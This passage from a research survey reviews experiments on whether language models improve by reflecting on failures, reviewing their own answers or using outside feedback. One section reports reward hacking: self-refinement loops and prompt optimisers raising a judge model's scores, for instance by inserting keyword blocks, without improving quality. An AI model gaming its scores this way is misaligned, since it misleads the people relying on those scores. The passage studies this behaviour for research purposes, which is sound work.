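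*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested which kinds of written reflection help, using nine models and 1,000 multiple-choice questions. After a wrong answer, the model received the correct one and wrote keywords for its error, general advice, instructions, an explanation of the mistake and a worked solution. A program blanked out the answer wherever it appeared in these texts. The model then tried the question again, either with one of the texts or told only that it had been wrong.

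GPT-4 got 214 questions wrong at first. When told only that its answers were wrong, it corrected 41 of them on a retry. It corrected 46 with keywords, 54 with advice, 63 with instructions, 90 with an explanation and 139 with a worked solution. Much of the improvement is probably due to leakage. A worked solution with the last line blanked out still gives away most of the answer, and Renze and Guven acknowledge that the longer reflections guided the model indirectly. Keywords and advice leak the least, and they added 5 and 13 questions to the result of a plain retry. But the model that wrote them had also seen the correct answer, which an agent at work would not have.

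Results varied widely among the other models. Llama 2 70B scored 48.1 percent with a plain retry and 59.1 percent with advice, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.3 percent with a plain retry and between 80.4 and 82.4 percent with each of the five kinds of reflection. Renze and Guven report that every kind of reflection significantly improved on the first answers. The plain retry did too, and scores could not fall because the models never reconsidered a right answer.

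### Matched comparisons on newer models

The main test by Bai and colleagues is the closest repetition of the Reflexion experiments on recent models. The agent makes one attempt at a task. If it fails, it retries up to five times with written reflections and, separately, up to five times without them, so both versions start from the same failure. The test used 640 cases from MiniWoB, a set of short tasks on web pages, and 100 shopping requests from WebShop.

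| Percent solved within six attempts | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | GLM-4.7-FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, plain retries | 87.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| MiniWoB, Reflexion | 88.9 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| WebShop, plain retries | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| WebShop, Reflexion | 51 | 55 | 46 |

On both benchmarks, Reflexion did better with two models and worse with the third. The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is too large to attribute to chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8 to 25 points. The other differences are small. None of the three models is among the strongest of 2026. The comparison also matches attempts and actions but not tokens, so the Reflexion agent had some extra computation.

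Two later methods for turning failures into notes also had mixed results. A version of ACE, which keeps adding entries to a playbook, beat plain retries in five of the six comparisons. A version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a single sheet of notes, beat plain retries in two. Both methods normally carry lessons from one task to another, but Bai and colleagues restricted them to failures on the current task.

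They also reran the ALFWorld and HotPotQA tests with GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and varied how often the agent could see its reflections. With reflections always visible, the agent completed 76.1 percent of ALFWorld's 134 household tasks within six attempts. Without them it completed 74.6 percent, a difference of two tasks. The control in the original ALFWorld experiment had also ended near 75 percent, but reflections had added 22 points. The two experiments used different models, prompts and numbers of attempts, any of which could explain why the benefit was smaller this time.

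The agent with reflections solved 15 household tasks that the agent without them missed, and missed 13 that the other solved, for a net gain of two. Some of this difference is due to chance. The best result, 81.3 percent, came from showing the reflections three times out of four. This may mean that it helps to leave the reflections out occasionally, but the confidence interval for the final gain over plain retries includes zero.

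Whether a comparison should match attempts or tokens depends on which is more limited. If each attempt takes an hour or changes something in the world, a long reflection can be worth writing to save one attempt. If attempts are quick and have no lasting effects, the tokens for a reflection could be used for another attempt instead.

Studies that account for token use have so far tested only small models, and reflection has done badly in these studies. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter code model scored 6.1 points lower with reflections than with fresh attempts, even though it produced 5.5 times as many tokens with reflections. A 7-billion-parameter model did equally well both ways but used 2.5 times as many tokens with reflections.

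*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared reflection with repeated sampling at exactly the same number of tokens. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 300 mathematics problems. No evaluator was available to pick out a correct answer, so the control took the most common answer from several attempts. With the smallest model, the published form of Reflexion never started a second attempt, because the model judged its own answer correct on every problem. Mirzaei therefore also tested a version that forced the model to reflect and retry three times. With the largest model, this version and Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer, scored between 3.6 and 10.1 points below the control. These models date from 2024 and are very small by current standards, so the results are a poor guide to what a strong model gains from the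 same number of tokens.

### Does the next attempt avoid the earlier fault?

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) checked whether failed second attempts had the same kind of fault as the first, to distinguish correction from luck.

Eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, were asked to supply new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new item needs a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it must not copy an item from a published test. In half of the sessions the models had to invent items, and in the other half they had to find existing trick questions that no such test used.

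Each model wrote four items in each of eight sessions. Of the 256 items, 59 were valid. The models then replaced every invalid item in four separate ways, once as a plain retry and once each after writing keywords, an explanation or instructions about what had gone wrong. The average pass rate rose from 0.23 to 0.44.

That near-doubling is about what would happen if second attempts passed as often as first ones. Valid items from the first round stayed in the count, so the pass rate could not fall, and if each replacement had the same 23 percent chance as a first draft, the rate would have reached 1 − 0.77², or 0.41. The actual average was 0.44, which includes the plain retries. When the models invented items, they ended at 0.28, slightly below the 0.31 that this calculation gives, but when they searched for existing questions, they reached 0.60 instead of 0.49, so in those sessions the second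 attempts were better than the first.

Of the replacements that failed, 85 percent had the same kind of fault as the item they replaced. A few faults were so common that many of these matches would occur by chance. When Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the faults at random within each group, 75 percent still matched. The models repeated the same kind of fault about 11 percentage points more often than chance would explain.

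The repeat rate was 88.8 percent after plain retries and about 84 percent after the three kinds of reflection. The difference was not statistically significant, and it partly reflects how the rate is calculated. The same fault recurred in 127 of 197 invalid items after a plain retry and in 127 after instructions. The rate is lower for instructions only because more of those replacements failed in some other way. Explanations look more promising, since they reduced repeated faults to 108 and improved the pass rate most, though the advantage was not significant for six of the eight models individually. Keywords and instructions did no better than a plain retry.

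In one session, o4-mini picked a riddle about lily pads that multiply exponentially, reasoning that it was widely shared but not part of any published test. The riddle is in fact a standard test item. On the second attempt, the model justified the same choice and submitted the riddle again. It had interpreted the rule correctly, but reasoning about the rule for longer did not correct its factual error about the riddle.

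The experiment has some weaknesses. Three language models judged the items, and an item failed if any of the three objected. Weatherhead and colleagues had two people check a fifth of the items. Agreement between the people and the models was only 0.54 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other about as well (0.55) before they discussed their differences. Errors by the judges could inflate the repeat rate, since a judge that wrongly marks one item as copied may well do the same with its replacement. The study also covers only one writing task, done without tools, and all eight models now have successors.

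Bai and colleagues counted how often agents acting in an environment exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions. In ALFWorld, 37.6 percent of attempts were exact repeats when the agent could not see its reflections, and 10.9 percent were when it could. On HotPotQA, the figures were 20.0 and 4.9 percent. None of 461 exact repeats succeeded.

So reflections did get the agent to try something different, but with reflections always visible, the final scores were hardly any better than without them. The new attempts probably often went wrong in new ways. Of the attempts with a changed sequence, 19 percent succeeded in ALFWorld and 6 percent on HotPotQA. If variety is all that a reflection provides, an agent can get it at no extra cost by raising the temperature after each failure, as one did in the HumanEval test by Kapoor and colleagues.

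### What the text added where it helped

Reflections that beat a retry control seem to have added something more specific than variety. In WebShop, they added a record of what had already worked. Bai and colleagues tested one request for a foundation in the shade MN4. On the first attempt, the agent selected the right shade but bought the wrong product.

The model then used VEX², which Bai and colleagues propose as an improvement on Reflexion. After each failure, the model lists the strategies still open, divides the remaining attempts among them and writes guidance for the next one. Here it kept the shade, assigned three of the five remaining attempts to a different product for sensitive skin and two to rechecking the first product's options, and ruled out repeating the same purchase. The agent found MN4 in another product on its second attempt and succeeded. A plain retry would have had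 to find the shade again and might have chosen the same product.

VEX² scored 1.6 to 17 points higher than plain retries in all six comparisons, though the gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be noise. With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, it solved every request that plain retries solved and 17 more. The researchers tested their own method on their own benchmark, and nobody else seems to have repeated the results yet.

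A record of a failure can also limit what the agent tries next. On another WebShop request, the agent with Reflexion kept its account of the first failure through five more attempts and never succeeded. The agent without reflections happened to pick a different product on its second attempt, and that product was right.

In Blocksworld, the message also named the first illegal step and the condition it violated. GPT-4 could not have learned this from a verdict alone, and the program that wrote the message was never wrong. A model that diagnoses its own failure is often wrong. When Olausson and colleagues had a stronger model write the explanations, the weaker model's repairs beat fresh drafts at every budget they tried. The weaker models had mostly failed to do this on APPS with their own explanations.

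They then recruited 16 programmers to comment on 40 faulty programs by GPT-4, with two comments per program, and had GPT-4 attempt 25 repairs from each comment. The share of repairs that passed the tests was 33.3 percent with GPT-4's own comments and 52.6 percent with the programmers' comments. Of GPT-4's 80 comments, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. The programmers also suggested large-scale changes, such as a different algorithm, somewhat more often, and occasionally wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

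A good comment can help most on hard problems, because fresh attempts rarely succeed there. On competition problems, GPT-3.5 gained up to 34 percent from repairing its own programs, relative to writing the same number of fresh drafts, but its gains on APPS as a whole were marginal. The programmers' comments raised the success rate of GPT-4's repairs on competition problems from 3.7 to 14.7 percent, though most repairs still failed.

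## Correction when the model must find its own mistake

In most of the retry experiments, an answer key, a set of tests or the environment determined whether an attempt had failed. An agent that writes a report or looks for the cause of a fault often has no such signal. If it reviews its own work, it has to find the mistake as well as fix it, and it may change things that were right.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model finding and correcting its own mistakes. The models they tested are long out of date, but later studies still build on the study's design.

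### Self-correction without oracle labels

Huang and colleagues chose three sets of questions on which earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA has 1,221 multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. The third set was the 100 HotPotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments, but this time the model had no access to Wikipedia.

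The model answered each question, wrote a review of its answer and answered again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as oracle labels showed that an answer was right, as in the original Reflexion experiment on HotPotQA. In the other, the model reviewed every answer and decided whether to change it. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each of the two larger sets, to limit the cost.

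| Percent correct | First answer | With oracle labels | Without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without oracle labels, self-correction lowered accuracy in every case where it had raised it with them. Guessing could also explain most of the largest gain with labels, GPT-3.5's rise from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so a model that knows its first answer is wrong can try two of the other four at random and find the right one half the time. That would have raised accuracy to 87.9 percent.

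The losses came from the models changing right answers to wrong ones. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its answers, but when it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. In one example, it correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day spends $75 in 30 days. When prompted to find problems with this answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation and gave a wrong answer. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often have some connection to the question, so a model looking for a better answer can easily switch to one of them.

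The wording of the review prompt probably explains part of the damage, since an instruction to find problems implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral prompts. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy fell from 91.5 to 91.0 percent on GSM8K and from 84.0 to 83.5 percent on CommonSenseQA, a net loss of one question out of 200 on each. Llama 2 70B still lost more than 20 points on GSM8K with the same wording.

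The wording of feedback can matter with newer models too. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned four of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" and none when given a critique of its reasoning that didn't suggest the answer was wrong. Twenty cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

### Fair comparisons

Self-correction takes several model calls, so Huang and colleagues argue that researchers should compare it with other methods that use the same number of calls. They give the example of multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine responses per problem and reached 83.0 percent accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2 percent.

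This comparison covers only debate. Mirzaei's later experiments with small models compared voting with a single model reviewing its own answer, using the same number of tokens for each, and voting did better there too.

It's less clear how much voting helps the strongest models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that voting over five answers raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3 to 99.0 percent on 1,037 practice questions for the American law school admission test. The paper treats this gain as negligible, but voting removed 18 of about 28 errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On an official test of 77 questions, however, GPT-5 made the same two errors in all five samples, so voting couldn't correct them. Voting can correct only mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. A model that gives the same wrong answer five times would probably also miss the error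 when reviewing its answer.

Huang and colleagues also object that self-correction can seem to help when the feedback mostly supplies an instruction that should have been in the first prompt. In one of the original Self-Refine experiments, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that it had to use all of them, but the feedback prompt asked it to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. After they added an explicit instruction to the first prompt, the first draft contained 81.8 percent of the concepts, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1 percent.

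### Finding an error and fixing it

A model may fail to correct itself because it doesn't notice the error or because it can't produce anything better. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error finding and correction separately. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning written by Google's PaLM 2 for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that change places. In one chain, PaLM 2 had to sort four words and dropped "hypochlorite" when it joined two partial lists. For four kinds of puzzle, people marked the first wrong step in each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth.

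Five models then looked for the first wrong step. GPT-4 got the best overall result, 52.9 percent, by judging each step with a yes or no. When it reasoned in writing about each step, it judged 91 percent of the chains correctly in the puzzles with moving objects but only 10 percent in logical deduction. More checking also produced more false alarms, probably because each check is another chance to see a mistake where there is none.

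To test how well PaLM 2 fixes mistakes, Tyen and colleagues supplied the correct location of the mistake. The harness removed the wrong step and everything after it, had PaLM 2 rewrite that step until it differed from the original (up to eight tries), and then had it finish the chain. Depending on the puzzle, this repaired 18 to 44 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled 0 to 11 percent of the right ones. Right answers could be spoiled because some of them followed from faulty reasoning. When the harness went back to a random step instead, it repaired only 5 to 22 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled 7 to 16 percent of the right ones.

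Using the location of the mistake helped, though most wrong answers stayed wrong. The model never read a correction, and the mistaken step was no longer in its context, so the experiment is better evidence for going back to the point before a known error than for telling a model about the error.

Someone or something still has to locate the error. Tyen and colleagues simulated error locators of varying accuracy and found that on most puzzles the gains from correction exceeded the losses once the locator was right about 60 to 70 percent of the time. None of the five models they tested was that accurate overall. A small model they trained to locate errors beat a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles but also fell short of the threshold.

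### People and models revising the same answers

People sometimes improve their work by reviewing it, so they are a useful comparison for models. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, had crowdworkers and five models do the same three tasks twice. They rated 908 film reviews from 1 to 10, matched answers to 709 maths questions with the reasoning behind them, and answered 250 questions about the order of events. In the second pass, they saw each question again with the earlier answer, which they could change.

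| First → second pass | Film ratings (squared error, lower is better) | Maths reasoning (% correct) | Order of events (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |

People improved on all three tasks, and no model did. The other two models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B, followed the same pattern. People changed fewer answers than the models did, and a larger share of the changes people made were improvements.

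The comparison slightly favors people, because they started out worse than the models on film ratings and the order of events and so had more room to improve. Tao and colleagues also had the models answer every question again without seeing their first answer, as a control. They ran no such control for people, who might have done better on a second try anyway.

This control shows how reading the first answer affected the models, compared with answering afresh. On film ratings, all five did significantly worse after reading it. On the maths task, reading it made no significant difference for four models and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly worse. On the order of events, Claude gained 1.8 points and the others were unaffected. Tao and colleagues write that they saw no significant gain over answering afresh, but by their own statistics Claude's 1.8-point gain was significant.

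The second-pass prompt attributed the earlier answer to "another annotator" and asked the model to agree or disagree. Tao and colleagues suspected that this encouraged changes, so they repeated the film ratings with a prompt that asked for a change only if the model found a specific error. The models then revised far fewer ratings, and their accuracy still fell, but by less.

On the maths task, the models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly tell where they had gone wrong. On film ratings, they changed right and wrong answers about equally often. Tao and colleagues then told the models which of their maths answers were wrong. Choosing at random among the three remaining options would have corrected 33 percent of them. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41 percent and Claude 37 percent, but Mistral and Llama corrected only 17 percent each.

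The two weakest models did worse than chance even with a reliable verdict, which complicates the claim that models can correct errors once they know about them. One possible reason is that they could still see the wrong answer, whereas Tyen and colleagues had removed it, and they were not told which step had failed.

Two newer models did no better on the maths task. GPT-5 mini went from 96.8 to 96.4 percent and GPT-5.2 from 84.2 to 83.1.

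### Why a second look could help at all

Tao and colleagues explain the models' failure with an argument from information theory. For a question with a limited set of answers, let p be the share of repeated runs in which the model gives the right answer. They define the information gain of a revision as

ΔI = log₂ p(after) − log₂ p(before)

A revision that raises p from 0.25 to 0.5 gains one bit. They claim that this gain can't be positive without outside information, because the model's first answer contains nothing the model didn't already have.

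The measurements fit the claim, but as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, ΔI is accuracy on a different scale, so it adds no separate evidence. The argument is too strong for problems with a definite solution. A maths question already contains all the information needed to answer it, so a model that gets it wrong needs more computation, which a second pass provides. A review could therefore help wherever checking an answer is easier than finding one.

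Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested such a problem. In Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the model has to assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only takes substitution. They compared this with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions, where a wrong answer may be hard to recognise. The models received no outside feedback. The shares of answers repaired and lost below follow from the counts that Stav and colleagues report:

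| | SAT: score (%) | SAT: errors repaired | SAT: right answers lost | HLE: score (%) | HLE: errors repaired | HLE: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35 → 65 | 50% | 6% | 9.5 → 12.5 | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 → 94 | 74% | 0% | 11.0 → 13.5 | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79 → 93 | 68% | 1% | 13.5 → 20.0 | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61 → 83 | 58% | 1% | 16.5 → 23.5 | 19% | 52% |

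The SAT results are the best evidence that a model can find and fix its own mistakes. The models corrected at least half of their errors and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro corrected all of its errors, raising its accuracy from 97 to 100 percent.

Scores on HLE also rose, but for a different reason. The models lost more than half of their right answers during review, but they had so few that the losses had little effect on their scores. By the break-even condition, review would raise Claude Haiku 4.5's score only if its failure rate was above 86 percent, and its actual rate was 89 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 34 percent on HLE, lost 27 percent of its right answers and gained about one point overall.

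Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern within BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Self-correction helped more on tasks that two language models had rated as easy to verify, and helped little or did harm on tasks such as recommending films. Self-correction can also do harm when no answer is clearly right. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns and its score fell slightly.

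None of these experiments included a control that used the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues' earlier objection about first prompts also applies here. The models might have done just as well on SAT if the first prompt had told them to check their assignment before answering.

*AstroAlertBench* (2026) reports encouraging results from a stronger model. In this test, models classify astronomical observations and then review the answers they were unsure about. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected a large share of its errors and changed no right answers to wrong ones, a statistically significant improvement. The rates reported for GPT-5.4 imply that, of 35 answers, it corrected six and changed three from right to wrong, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no corrections and introduced no errors. The samples are small, but Opus 4.7 improved its answers by reviewing them, which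 Huang and colleagues' models could not do, at least on this task.

### Self-checks during a longer task

An agent in the middle of a task has no final answer to review, so it has to check its work as it goes. *ReFlect* (Fan Huang, 2026) tested this in a pilot study with Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, two models from 2024. Each model attempted 60 problems from six areas, including software repair, household planning and olympiad maths. The prompt told the model to stop every three steps and go through a checklist covering the state of the task, consistency, its assumptions, its direction and what to do next.

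The checks changed an answer in one of Qwen's 60 runs and in none of Llama's. The study audited 100 reflections, and 90 were formulaic statements that found no problem. Agents with self-checks did not do better in any area than the same agents without them or a model that simply answered step by step. The extra text also used up so much space that a quarter of Llama's runs were cut short.

With 60 runs per model, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 9 percent. Fan Huang was also arguing for a rival system in which program code outside the model checks the output and triggers retries. But the larger tests in the same paper show a similar contrast between methods with and without an outside signal. Over 300 problems, the two models averaged 15.0 percent with a single answer, 13.4 percent with Self-Refine and 19.2 percent with Reflexion, which received feedback from the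 environment. These results come from single runs, and Reflexion also had three attempts.

A model may overlook an error partly because of where the error appears in the prompt. Chat models read their input in labelled parts, such as the user's messages, tool outputs and their own earlier text. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among the model's own thoughts and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions, they added a copy of the claim as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory.

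When an error appeared only in its own thoughts, Llama 3.3 70B pointed it out in none of 30 maths problems, compared with 26 of 30 when a copy of the error also appeared in the memory. With the same change, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 16 to 28 out of 30. A copy without a role label also helped, so part of the effect came from setting the incorrect claim apart.

Moving a claim led the models to explicitly reject more errors but did not improve their final accuracy. Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections, and the models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error. The experimenters also had to know which claim was wrong before they could copy it. In real use, the agent would first have to find the error, which is the hard part.

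### Improving work against the model's own scores

An essay or a plan may have no right answer to check against, so a model can instead score its own draft, revise it and repeat until the score stops rising. This works only if the score measures quality. Otherwise the model may learn to raise the score without improving the draft, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used two copies of a model to revise 23 college application essays. One copy scored each essay and suggested improvements, and the other rewrote it. After five rounds, experienced readers graded all the versions by the same criteria, without knowing which round each came from.

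With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which levelled off and fell in the last round. Readers saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation, while their ratings of depth, detail and style stalled or declined.

When GPT-3.5 judged one essay at a time, without the conversation, its scores stayed close to the readers', so it was not simply a bad judge. The gap appeared when the judge and the writer could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw more. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. If so, a harness could reduce the problem by having the judge read only the latest draft. GPT-4's scores as a judge were also too high, but the readers' scores rose in the later rounds, so its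 revisions did seem to help.

The same problem has appeared in newer experiments with other kinds of loop. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program used a language model to repeatedly rewrite another model's prompt to get higher scores from a judge. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the program changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with a block of them. This raised the scores, although the keywords added nothing of substance. The judge had also seemed more reliable than it was, because it agreed with human labels on 80 percent of the 15 cases used to tune it but on only 51.9 percent of the full set of 54.

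The effect can be much larger when the scores are used to train the model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about GSM8K problems, with their usual step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 percent. Even when judges from three model families all had to agree, they accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers. Zhou attributes the problem to the judge seeing the proposed answer and rating how plausible it looks. A judge that was not anchored on the proposed answer accepted no wrong answers during training.

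## Correct and incorrect feedback from outside the model

An agent that gets feedback from a test, a user or another model doesn't have to find its mistake alone, but it still has to use the feedback and notice when the feedback is wrong. Researchers have mostly studied these two abilities separately.

### Hints from a model that knows the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested how far models can improve when the feedback is about as good as it can be. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a feedback writer comments on the error, with access to the correct answer and, where one exists, a full worked solution. The solver then rereads the question, all its earlier answers and the comments on them, and tries again. This continues until it answers correctly or has used ten rounds.

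The study compared three grades of feedback. The simplest was only a statement that the answer was wrong. For the middle grade, the solver saw the correct answer and wrote a comment itself. For the best grade, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comment. A filter masked the final answer wherever it appeared in a comment, but usually left the intermediate steps in place.

The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, two Llama 4 models (Scout and Maverick), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), difficult science questions (GPQA), and five-digit multiplication in decimal and hexadecimal (base 16).

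Detailed comments helped much more than a bare verdict. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison only with the Llama models, because of the cost of running Claude:

| Gain from GPT-4.1 mini's comments over a bare verdict (points) | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.7 | 10.6 |

With detailed comments, Maverick solved 73.3 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, a gain of 26.7 points. That is eight problems, as the test has only 30. Both versions allowed the same number of attempts, so the gain probably comes from what the comments contained. Some comments were close to a solution, as in the experiment by Renze and Guven, because a comment could explain every step except the last.

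Even so, every solver stopped improving before it reached the ceiling that Jiang and colleagues estimated for each task. Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The best models ended 15 to 25 percent below the ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 percent below it on GPQA. Both versions of Claude eventually got almost all the decimal multiplications right, but no model got more than 20 percent of the hexadecimal ones. The comments on hexadecimal problems could include all the partial products, leaving only the final addition to the solver. Failures at that point seem to come more from trouble with base-16 arithmetic than from resistance to feedback.

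The multiple-choice questions provide the clearest evidence that models underuse feedback, because they don't require an estimated ceiling. A GPQA question has four options, so a solver that rules out an option after each wrong answer should be right by the fourth attempt, even with no knowledge of the subject. Maverick had up to ten rounds with a bare verdict and reached 85.9 percent. On most of the remaining questions, it must have repeated options already marked wrong, much as agents sometimes repeat a failed action. Jiang and colleagues also observed that models often stayed with one or two options for many rounds.

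### How the ceiling and the resistance label work

Jiang and colleagues define the ceiling as the accuracy of an ideal model that acts on all the feedback it receives. This ceiling can be below 100 percent because some comments were wrong or too vague to help, even though the feedback's writer had the answer.

Another model, o4-mini, classified the questions that the two versions of Claude still got wrong after ten rounds, to separate bad feedback from good feedback that the solver did not use. For each question, it read the first five answers, the feedback on them and the correct solution, then chose one of six explanations. These included wrong feedback, a solver that did not follow the feedback, a problem that was too hard and a formatting problem.

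Jiang and colleagues refer to this classification for the calculation of the ceiling, so they presumably added the failures blamed on the solver back to its score. If a solver ends with accuracy A and o4-mini blames it for a share s of its remaining failures, then

ceiling = A + s·(1 − A)

A solver that ends at 80 percent, with 70 percent of its failures due to resistance, would have a ceiling of 94 percent. If the estimate works this way, the gap below the ceiling and the share of failures due to resistance both report the same judgements by o4-mini, so neither confirms the other.

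o4-mini labelled all of Claude's remaining failures on AIME as "feedback resistance", along with about 72 percent on TriviaQA and about 64 percent on MMLU Pro. On GPQA, it gave that label to all of the failures without extended thinking and 85.7 percent with extended thinking, which is probably six questions out of seven. Two people also labelled 50 failures from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96 percent of the time.

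Even with high agreement, the meaning of the label is unclear, because a solver that ignores good feedback and one that tries to use it but makes a new mistake both end up with a wrong answer. o4-mini could have classified a problem as too hard for the solver, but the published breakdown has only three groups (resistance, poor feedback and other), so we can't tell from it how many of the AIME failures happened because the problem was too hard.

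Their printed example of resistance is an MMLU question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Scout chose wheat and mentioned Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding wheat varieties. GPT-4.1 mini replied that the revolution had started with a particular, unnamed cereal and advised Scout to review the timeline. Scout chose wheat again. It failed to act on the comment, but wheat is a defensible answer, since accounts of the Green Revolution usually begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, and the comment offered no argument for any other crop.

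### Possible causes and partial remedies

Jiang and colleagues changed their conclusion about whether models resist correction more when they are confident. At first they measured confidence by the average probability that the model assigned to each token of its first answer, and this did not predict how much the model would improve. In the final version of the paper, they used semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly, and found that models did resist correction more when they were confident. The two results are compatible, because token probabilities also depend on how many ways there are to phrase the same answer.

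Other explanations found less support:

- Familiarity with the subject made no consistent difference to Llama 3.3 on PopQA, judging by how often people view the relevant Wikipedia pages.
- Longer calculations were not harder to correct. Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.
- The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. At least one of them failed on 141 of the five-digit multiplications, but all three failed on only one. The overlap was larger on AIME, at five problems out of 14.

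The checks on familiarity and calculation length each used only one model, so they are stronger evidence against an effect in all models than against an effect in some models.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to get Scout and Maverick past the plateau. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Combining this with a filter worked better. In each round the model wrote 25 answers, and the harness discarded any the model had already tried and picked one of the rest at random. This improved scores on both multiple-choice and other tasks, though they stayed below the ceiling.

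With this filter, the harness applies the verdict, so the model does not have to. On a four-option question, the procedure can fail only if all 25 answers repeat rejected options in most rounds. In such cases, the model hardly ever produces the right option, even after several comments that point towards it.

### Complaints from users

Newer models look better at using feedback in a study of ordinary conversations. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected 1,000 cases in which a user had objected to a model's reply. They left out objections that only expressed a personal preference, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3 8B each wrote two separate revisions of each reply, one with the objection and one without it. The revision without the objection is a control, since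 the model gets a second attempt either way. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision resolved the user's issue.

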